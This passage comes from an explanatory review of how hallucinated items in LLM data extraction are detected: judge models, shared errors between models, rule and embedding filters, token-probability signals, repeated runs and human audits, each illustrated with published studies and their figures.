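Repeating the check might catch more errors, but the study does not show how much an extraction pipeline would gain by checking the same items three times. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. However, GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, so a hallucination that one run missed may not have been in that run's answers.

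Judges have also done poorly with clinical summaries. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models agreed only weakly with radiologists about which summaries contained hallucinations. The judges missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist. More detailed scoring instructions helped some models and made others worse.

### When a true addition counts as an error

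Some disagreements between judge models and people come from different ideas of what a hallucination is. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare answers to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. One question asked for the city on the River Yarra, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". One model's answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, and a judge instructed to flag unsupported claims labeled the answer hallucinated.

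The judge, GPT-5 mini, flagged 73 (52.9%) of 138 answers that two people had rated as factually correct. After another model cut each answer to its core, the judge flagged 32 (23.2%), so elaboration explained more than half of the false alarms.

In extraction, true but unsupported additions are also hallucinated items, so many of the flags counted as false alarms would be correct. They are false alarms only if the aim is to find false statements. Most extracted items are short, like the trimmed answers, so elaboration is more likely to matter for free-text fields such as summaries.

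The wording of the instructions affects some judges far more than others. When told to flag anything the reference did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 answers from Mistral 7B that people had rated as correct. When told to flag only contradictions and false details, it flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 under the first instructions and 24 under the second. Opus looks better by the study's standard, but it may have failed to flag true additions as instructed. A judge that does this could accept type 2 diabetes in the metformin record as a reasonable inference. The study has no human labels for whether the reference supports each answer, so it cannot show which model followed the stricter instructions better.

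### Errors that the extractor and the judge share

If a model lists type 2 diabetes because most people on metformin have it, a judge model that has learned the same association may accept "Started metformin" as evidence. The risk seems greatest when the same model extracts and checks the items, but a model can still catch some of its own mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that checking is a narrower task than writing, and that the model can look up the specific claim in the source. In Scidonia's second pass, GPT-5.4 checked the relations it had extracted against the cited phrases, which removed nearly all the unsupported ones.

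The most direct test of this risk uses medical images instead of text. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models judge their own and one another's wrong answers, without revealing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

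When the question was asked again with the answer hidden, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. Extracting an item twice with the same model may therefore be a weak check. The models did better when they had to look for one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative. Comparing an item with a specific passage is a similar task, which may be why checking text against its source can work better than these results suggest.

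Reviewing with a different model helps in some settings. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews also contain no raw model output, which makes the comparison less reliable.

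Models from different developers still share many errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence, and every judge left undecided some claims that the reference classed as supported or refuted, often the same ones. In extraction, a validator that kept only items with a positive verdict would delete any of these shared claims that were supported, whichever judge it used. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed GPT-4.1-mini's flags using the same passages. It confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but repeated 48% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors. Masimov and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as an independent judge, although it had written the answers.

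A different type of model may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper model built only to return verdicts, and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by only 16% to 21%, but that can still be more than chance. If two judges were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong.

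Models also make the same errors as each other when extracting data. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four models from different developers extract 22 fields from each of 91 papers on brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of the 1,994 items, and 14.2% of these shared answers did not match the experts' reference. Allowing for differences in wording reduced this to 4.7%, or 43 items. By that measure, each model was wrong about 18% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only about two of the 1,994 items, and would give the same wrong answer on even fewer.

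The models received the same converted text and the same prompt, so a conversion error or an ambiguous field could have misled all of them. Agreement was most informative for simple fields. Before any allowance for differences in wording, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple fields but only 38.1% for the most complex ones, where the models rarely agreed.

Newer models also tend to get the same fields wrong. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, both models were wrong in 15 of 384 fields, while one was wrong and the other fully correct in 14. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore miss about half of these errors if their wrong answers matched. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports an older, more favourable result, in which combining GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus cut hallucinations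 from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

These studies compare extractors with one another. To find out whether a judge is more lenient towards its own extractions, researchers would have to give several models the same hallucinated items, as Jin and colleagues did with answers about images. In the chemistry project, bin Javaid and colleagues came close to this by testing all nine pairings of three models as extractor and judge, including the three in which a model checked its own records. They used the results to choose a pair with a high F1 score and a low cost. Both models in that pair come from OpenAI, so they may share more errors than models from different developers would.

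## Combining automatic checks with human review

Every automatic check misses some hallucinated items, and a judge model can make the same mistakes as the extractor. Large projects therefore run several checks in a row and have people read a small part of the output. The quality of the final annotations depends on which items those people read and how many errors they notice.

### Ordering the checks by cost

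If each check deletes whatever it flags, the order of the checks does not affect the final database, because an item stays only if it passes all of them. The order does affect the cost. With two checks, the cost per item is

c₁ + (1 − d₁) × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second check, and d₁ is the share of items the first one deletes. At the prices Barrow and colleagues estimated, having GPT-4.1 judge a million items costs about $2,000. A nearly free rule that first deletes 13% of them saves $260. Showing the judge only the doubtful items saves far more.

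Every extra check deletes some correct items. Suppose two checks each catch 80% of the hallucinated items and delete 3% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96% and delete 5.9%. If they tend to miss the same hallucinated items, the second check catches far fewer new ones. A person who reads the flagged items can restore the correct ones, which is a reason to delete only the clear cases automatically.

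### Substance use diagnoses in 919,783 notes

*A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its purpose was to find diagnoses of substance use disorders in doctors' notes. Hospitals also record diagnoses using ICD-10, an international coding system, but substance use disorders often go uncoded, partly because doctors avoid a diagnosis that carries stigma.

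The notes came from January 2023 and belonged to 178,467 patients with at least one substance-related code. For each note, Llama 3.1 8B had to return the text of any diagnosis in each of 11 categories, such as alcohol, opioids and caffeine, or nothing if there was none. The checks then ran roughly in order of cost:

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by Llama 3.1 8B | 919,783 notes | 622,551 items from 390,081 notes |
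| Phrase rules | 622,551 items | 81,368 deleted |
| Embedding similarity | 541,183 items | 9,457 deleted |
| Judge model (gpt-oss-20b) | Items without a matching code, from 80,006 notes | About 77% accepted |
| Expert review | 100 of those notes | Agreement with the judge on 87.7% of items |

The judge received about a fifth of the notes that had an extracted item, and the expert, a clinical psychologist, read about one in 800 of those.

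### Phrase rules

The rules apply to the extracted text, not the whole note. An item must contain at least one phrase from an inclusion list, such as "disorder", "abuse", "moderate", "remiss" or the name of a substance. It must contain no phrase from an exclusion list, which includes "history", "denies", "years", "treat", "quit" and "drink".

Mahbub and colleagues deliberately made the rules strict. If the pipeline misses a diagnosis, the patient's codes stay as they were, whereas a false diagnosis of addiction can affect treatment and stay in the patient's record for years.

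But the rules can easily delete correct items. "Alcohol use disorder, in remission for 3 years" is a diagnosis and contains "remiss", which is on the inclusion list, but the rules delete it because it also contains "years". They delete "Opioid use disorder, on methadone treatment" because "treatment" contains "treat". These examples are invented, but the deletion rates suggest that such cases may be common. The rules deleted 22.4% of the opioid items and only 6.2% of the cocaine items. Doctors often treat opioid use disorder with medication, and the exclusion list contains "mg", so notes about opioids may use more of the excluded terms.

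The rules can also miss a negation. If the note reads "denies alcohol use disorder" and the model returns only "alcohol use disorder", the item passes because the rule does not take the word "denies" into account.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

The next check looks for text in the note that resembles the item. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

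similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

The program slides a window of the same length as the item across the note, one character at a time, and calculates the embedding similarity between the item and the text in the window. It deletes the item if the highest similarity is below 0.65. The program uses a window because an embedding of the whole note would obscure a diagnosis that takes up only a few words. Unlike edit distance, this method can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

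It cannot detect a missing negation either. Like a text search, it ignores the words around a match, so chest pain and stroke from the metformin record would both score 1.

### What the 14.59% deletion figure contains

According to the paper's abstract, the two filters removed 14.59% of the extracted items as "unsupported, irrelevant, or structurally implausible". This percentage shouldn't be read as a hallucination rate, because 90% of the deletions came from phrase rules that don't use the note. Only the similarity check compares items with their source, and it deleted 1.5% of all items.

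The percentages in this table are shares of the items the model extracted:

| Category | Extracted items | Deleted by phrase rules | Deleted by similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 261,037 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Nicotine | 87,046 | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Cocaine | 65,796 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Opioids | 63,123 | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Caffeine | 1,567 | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Inhalants | 1,332 | 25.1% | 31.9% |
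| All 11 categories | 622,551 | 13.1% | 1.5% |

Some items the rules deleted were probably hallucinated, and others were real text from the note that was not a diagnosis, such as advice to stop smoking. Mahbub and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of how many items are spurious, but they did not measure how many of the deleted items were correct. An expert could have estimated that number by reading a few hundred deleted items.

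The high rates for caffeine and inhalants have a different cause. The researchers looked at some of the flagged items and found that most came from notes with almost no content, such as "consult completed" or "see admission note". For these notes, the model had invented a diagnosis in every category. Genuine caffeine and inhalant diagnoses are so rare that a few hundred invented ones make up a large share of the total.

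At most 406 notes can have lost an item to the similarity check in all 11 categories, because each note gives at most one item per category and, according to the published counts, the check deleted only 406 caffeine items. If there were that many such notes, they would account for 4,466 of the check's 9,457 deletions, almost half. A program could catch these cases with less computation by skipping very short notes before extraction.

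Changing the threshold shows the same pattern. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 increases the number of deleted caffeine items only from 400 to 414, as expected if those items resemble nothing in the note. The number of deleted alcohol items rises from 972 to 2,270, which means that many of them are borderline cases, and some are probably correct paraphrases.

### Diagnoses without a matching code

The judge model, gpt-oss-20b, examined only diagnoses for which the visit had no matching ICD-10 code. It marked each item correct or incorrect and wrote a correction for the incorrect ones. The paper reports F1 scores against the judge's version. With exact matching, an accepted item scores 1 and a corrected one scores 0, so the overall score of 0.77 means the judge accepted about 77% of the items. The accepted share ranged from 84% for alcohol to 58% for inhalants.

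Nearly a quarter of these items were wrong in the judge's view, even though they had passed both filters. Many came from standard template text or from the patient's own account. In others, the model had inferred a diagnosis from a description such as "heavy drinker". In all these cases, the relevant words are in the note, so a similarity search finds them.

The exact-match score was 0.775 when the psychologist's review of 100 notes served as the reference, and 0.80 when the judge's verdicts on the same notes did. The psychologist and the judge agreed on 92% of all decisions, but this includes categories in which the model had extracted nothing. For the extracted items without a code, they agreed on 87.7%. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that works better than kappa when most items belong to one class, was 0.80. Only one expert reviewed the notes, so the study cannot show whether a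 second one would have agreed more often.

Several disagreements were about stimulants. The judge sometimes rejected an amphetamine diagnosis because the passage mentioned only a "stimulant", even though the note named the drug elsewhere.

Using codes to select items for the judge reduces the number of items to review, but it can miss invented diagnoses. A matching code means the patient probably has the disorder, but the note may not mention it. If a patient has an alcohol code and the note contains only "see admission note", an invented alcohol diagnosis matches the code and never reaches the judge, so the similarity check has to catch it.

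The codes are also weak evidence that the extraction is accurate. Notes and codes agreed for 99.91% of visits in the inhalant category, but only 0.07% of patients had an inhalant code, so a model that never reported an inhalant disorder would have agreed with the codes about as often. For alcohol, where positive and negative answers were both common, agreement was 75.28%.

### Predicting later care

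The final test uses events that happened after the notes were written. If the extracted diagnoses are real, they should help predict which patients will receive specialist addiction care. Between February and April 2023, 28.9% of patients received it. Mahbub and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who received this care gets a higher score than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.76 with the codes alone, 0.80 with the extracted diagnoses alone, and 0.84 with both.

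The extracted text evidently contains useful information that the codes lack, but we can't infer much about hallucinations from this. The codes entered the prediction as a yes or no for each substance, while the extracted text kept its wording, including how severe the disorder was. That detail could raise the AUC even if some of the diagnoses were invented. The paper gives no AUC for the unfiltered items, so it does not show whether filtering improved the predictions.

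Another comparison covers 7,014 patients with an extracted alcohol diagnosis but no alcohol code. Of these, 32.2% received specialist care, about the same as the 30.8% in a group where notes and codes agreed. But every patient in the study had a code for some substance, so these patients may have received specialist care for a substance other than alcohol. The paper describes the second group as 144,867 patients with both an alcohol code and an extracted diagnosis, but only about 98,900 patients had an alcohol code, so the group probably also includes patients with neither.

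### Token probability as a warning sign

Most projects have no second record like the ICD-10 codes, so they need another way to choose items for review. One option is to use the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, on the assumption that an uncertain value should contain at least one low-probability token.

Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, used language models to extract the percentage of disability and the compensation for each injury from Argentine court decisions about traffic accidents. They looked for a threshold on the lowest token probability in each answer that would separate right answers from wrong ones. They found none, because some correct answers had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high ones. The test set had only 120 samples, and the paper gives no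 figures for this experiment.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, measured the signal on 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, about 27% of which were wrong. Here AUC is the probability that a correct field gets a higher score than a wrong one:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 |
| Agreement between two different prompts | 0.828 |
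| Match with the scanned text and its legibility | 0.896 |
| All signals except stated confidence and the five runs | 0.928 |

Token probability is therefore somewhat informative, but not enough to give a clean threshold, which is consistent with the Argentine result. A model can assign high probability to a digit it copies from a bad scan. Constrained decoding may make token probability less informative, since it scales up the probabilities of the values it allows.

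The last three rows are not entirely comparable with the others, because Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields to combine the measurements behind them. He works for a company that sells document processing. The paper reports that 99.1% of fields were correct among the 80% with the highest scores. This is impossible because only 73.3% of all fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking could reach at most 91.6% (73.3 divided by 80).

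The two prompts in the table lead to different mistakes. The first prompt requests each field by name, which encourages the model to fill it. The second tells the model to scan the document and list the values it finds. If the model gives a value in response to the first prompt but doesn't mention that field in response to the second, it may have invented the value. Running the first prompt again would be a weaker check, because it would again encourage the model to fill the field.

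### Repeated runs and agreement between models

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested repetition with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one task, each model read ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue five times and decided whether each paper met 23 reporting criteria. Two reviewers with scientific training made the same decisions. Where the reviewers agreed with each other, the majority answer from a model's five runs matched theirs this often:

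| Split between the five runs | Match with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

A different answer from even one run is therefore a strong reason to check an item. The workload is manageable, since the share of items with any disagreement between runs ranged from about 7% for GPT-5.5 to 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But about one in 15 unanimous answers was wrong by the reviewers' standard, and a person who checks only the items with disagreement will miss these errors.

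The same study's other task suggests roughly how many errors repetition misses. The models extracted measurements and experimental conditions from 18 papers on a heart protein. Across all models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. On average, a single run got about 11% of the values wrong, so about 40% of its errors were in fields that the model got wrong every time. Comparing the runs would not reveal these errors if the model gave the same wrong value each time.

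Spreading the runs over different models works better than repeating one model. For the reporting criteria, five runs of one model matched the reviewers at best 89.2% of the time, while a vote between five models matched them 93.3% of the time. Models can still agree on a wrong value. In the study by Sanlier and colleagues, 4.7% of the answers shared by all four models were wrong.

High agreement between runs can coexist with poor accuracy. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, extracted details of drunk-driving offences from 200 Slovak verdicts. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra agreed on the status of the driver's licence with a kappa of 0.90, but the kappa between the model and the reference was 0.51. Many verdicts don't mention the licence, and the instructions didn't specify whether to treat it as valid in those cases. The model apparently made the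 same choice each time.

Disagreement can indicate an unclear instruction as well as a wrong item. The human annotators also disagreed about why the police had stopped the driver, because erratic driving could count as a traffic violation or as a sign of drinking. After the researchers revised the definitions and categories, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%. Improving a definition corrects many items at once, without a reviewer having to correct each one.

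### Which items go to a person

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) turns signals like these into a rule. A number from a clinical trial gets high confidence only if every run returned the same value, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model did not have to calculate or infer anything. Confidence is medium if only a majority of runs agree, or if matching the group of patients took some deduction. A field also gets high confidence if every run returned "not reported", which is risky because a fact the model misses every time then looks as safe as one it finds every time.

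The type of field can guide the choice too. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. It was right for 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields. Simple rules can detect most of the mistakes in dates and numbers. The paper recommends that people always read the categories and text fields, where the errors involve negation, synonyms and clinical intent.

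All these methods select items that look suspicious, so they miss errors that look normal. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the accepted items. If they find no errors in 300 items, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, assuming they would have noticed every error.

Checking a random sample by hand can also reveal a repeated error. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used a language model to draft records about research papers, and the authors checked the records. One check of 372 values in 31 records found 19 errors, all in the same field. The pipeline had entered "mixed" by default as the origin of the data, where the papers described the data as written by people or generated by AI. The authors could then correct the field in the whole collection. Comparing repeated runs might have missed the error, since each run could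 have entered the same default.

### An audit of 13,744 decisions

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed human audit of extracted items. The dataset consists of structured records that Gemini models and simple rules extracted from 300,720 hospital discharge summaries for about €1,900. The pipeline enforced the schema and retried invalid output, but it did not check whether the source supported each item.

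Three doctors compared the models' output with the original text for ten sections of the summaries, with 171 cases per section. Two doctors independently read 50 of the 171. In total, they made 13,744 decisions about single items:

| Label | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 231 | 1.7% | Insulin missing from the medication list |
| Wrong attribute | 157 | 1.1% | A single dose of furosemide recorded as one dose a day |
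| Altered meaning | 42 | 0.3% | Another quantity on a calcium label recorded as the dose |
| Fabrication | 14 | 0.1% | "Stents" recorded as coronary artery stents |
| Wrong boundaries | 10 | 0.1% | A passage that ends two lines too early |
| Ambiguous | 992 | 7.2% | A range of 40–80 mg recorded as a dose of 80 mg |

An error that two doctors noticed counts twice. The doctors' fabrication category is narrower than hallucination defined as content the source doesn't support. It leaves out a daily dose of furosemide and a wrong quantity of calcium, though the source supports neither. Including wrong attributes and altered meanings raises the rate from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

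These rates are low, but a patient's record contains many items. For past medical history, 95.2% of the items were correct, but only 72.8% of the patients had a history with no errors. The accuracy figures also exclude ambiguous items, which make up 24.2% of the decisions on discharge medications. Many of these notes omitted a drug's strength. One doctor routinely marked such items as ambiguous while the others approved them, so the size of this category depends partly on which doctor reviewed the items.

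The audit also shows that automatic deletion can remove more valid items than unsupported ones. The doctors approved roughly 12,300 items. A validator with a valid loss of 3%, like the filter for Italian tax judgments, would delete about 370 of these while removing at most 213 unsupported items. With so few errors, it makes more sense to flag items than to delete them.

Many of the errors need correction instead of deletion. For example, if the patient did receive furosemide and only the frequency is wrong, deleting the whole item would turn a wrong attribute into an omission.

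### Omissions that remain after deletion

Omissions were the most common error in the audit, accounting for 231 of 454 errors, excluding ambiguous items. Deletion cannot reduce this number, because a validator checks only items already in the record. If the model finds 90% of the facts and the validator keeps 97% of the correct items, the final record contains 87.3% of the facts.

Empty fields need their own check. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was answering "not specified" when the source paper gave the information, which a check of only the filled fields would have missed. Invented values were rare, and most wrongly inserted values came from another part of the source paper, such as the number of participants at the start of a study instead of the number at follow-up. Reviewers can read the source for a random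 sample of empty fields, which also lets them estimate how many facts are missing.

A second extraction can recover some of the missing facts. The closest measurement comes from a related task, choosing which papers belong in a literature review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two identical runs of GPT-5.4 missed 55 and 54 of 316 relevant papers. Keeping every paper that either run selected reduced the number missed to 40, so the second run recovered about a quarter of the first one's omissions. Items added by a second extraction can also be hallucinated, so they have to go through all the same checks.

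### How well reviewers catch errors

Human review is often the last step, and reviewers make mistakes. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, clinicians who extracted data from eye surgery patients' charts without help were right 82.28% of the time. When they could see an AI tool's output, they were right 97.07% of the time.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the tool's errors the reviewers corrected:

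| Task | Error rate of the tool alone | Error rate with a reviewer | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as dates of surgery | 3.52% | 1.10% | 69% |
| Advanced, such as complications | 7.38% | 4.40% | 40% |

This estimate depends on both rates covering the same charts, and it is net of any errors reviewers introduced by changing correct values. If it is about right, reviewers missed more than half of the errors in the difficult fields, where review matters most.

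When people extract data by hand, their errors seem to be mostly oversights. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found AI-assisted review more accurate than manual review, especially for details that are easy to miss, such as a family history of cancer. The paper suggests that a reviewer with many notes to read may stop at the first plausible value. A list of extracted items shortens the search, but only for facts that the model found. A reviewer who relies on the list may be even less likely to notice an omission, though the study does not report a test of this.

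Reviewers also disagree about what is doubtful. *QuanReview* (2026) is a tool for settling conflicts between human and model annotations. Five of its reviewers worked through the same ten documents and could flag any conflict they were unsure about. Their agreement on which ones to flag was no better than chance (kappa = −0.01). In the study by Romanov and colleagues, the two reviewers gave different answers for 20.9% of the reporting criteria. Comparison with the models' outputs also exposed mistakes in the human reference data for the heart protein, including a wrong temperature and a wrong conversion factor, because nearly all the outputs differed from the reference data in the same places.

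Planting known errors would measure a reviewer's recall directly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) did this with a language model as the reviewer. The model accepted nine of ten false publication dates and missed swaps of whole rows and columns that put wrong data into 40 cells. It cited page numbers for some of the false entries. None of these studies tested human reviewers this way, although mixing a few false items into their normal work would be enough.
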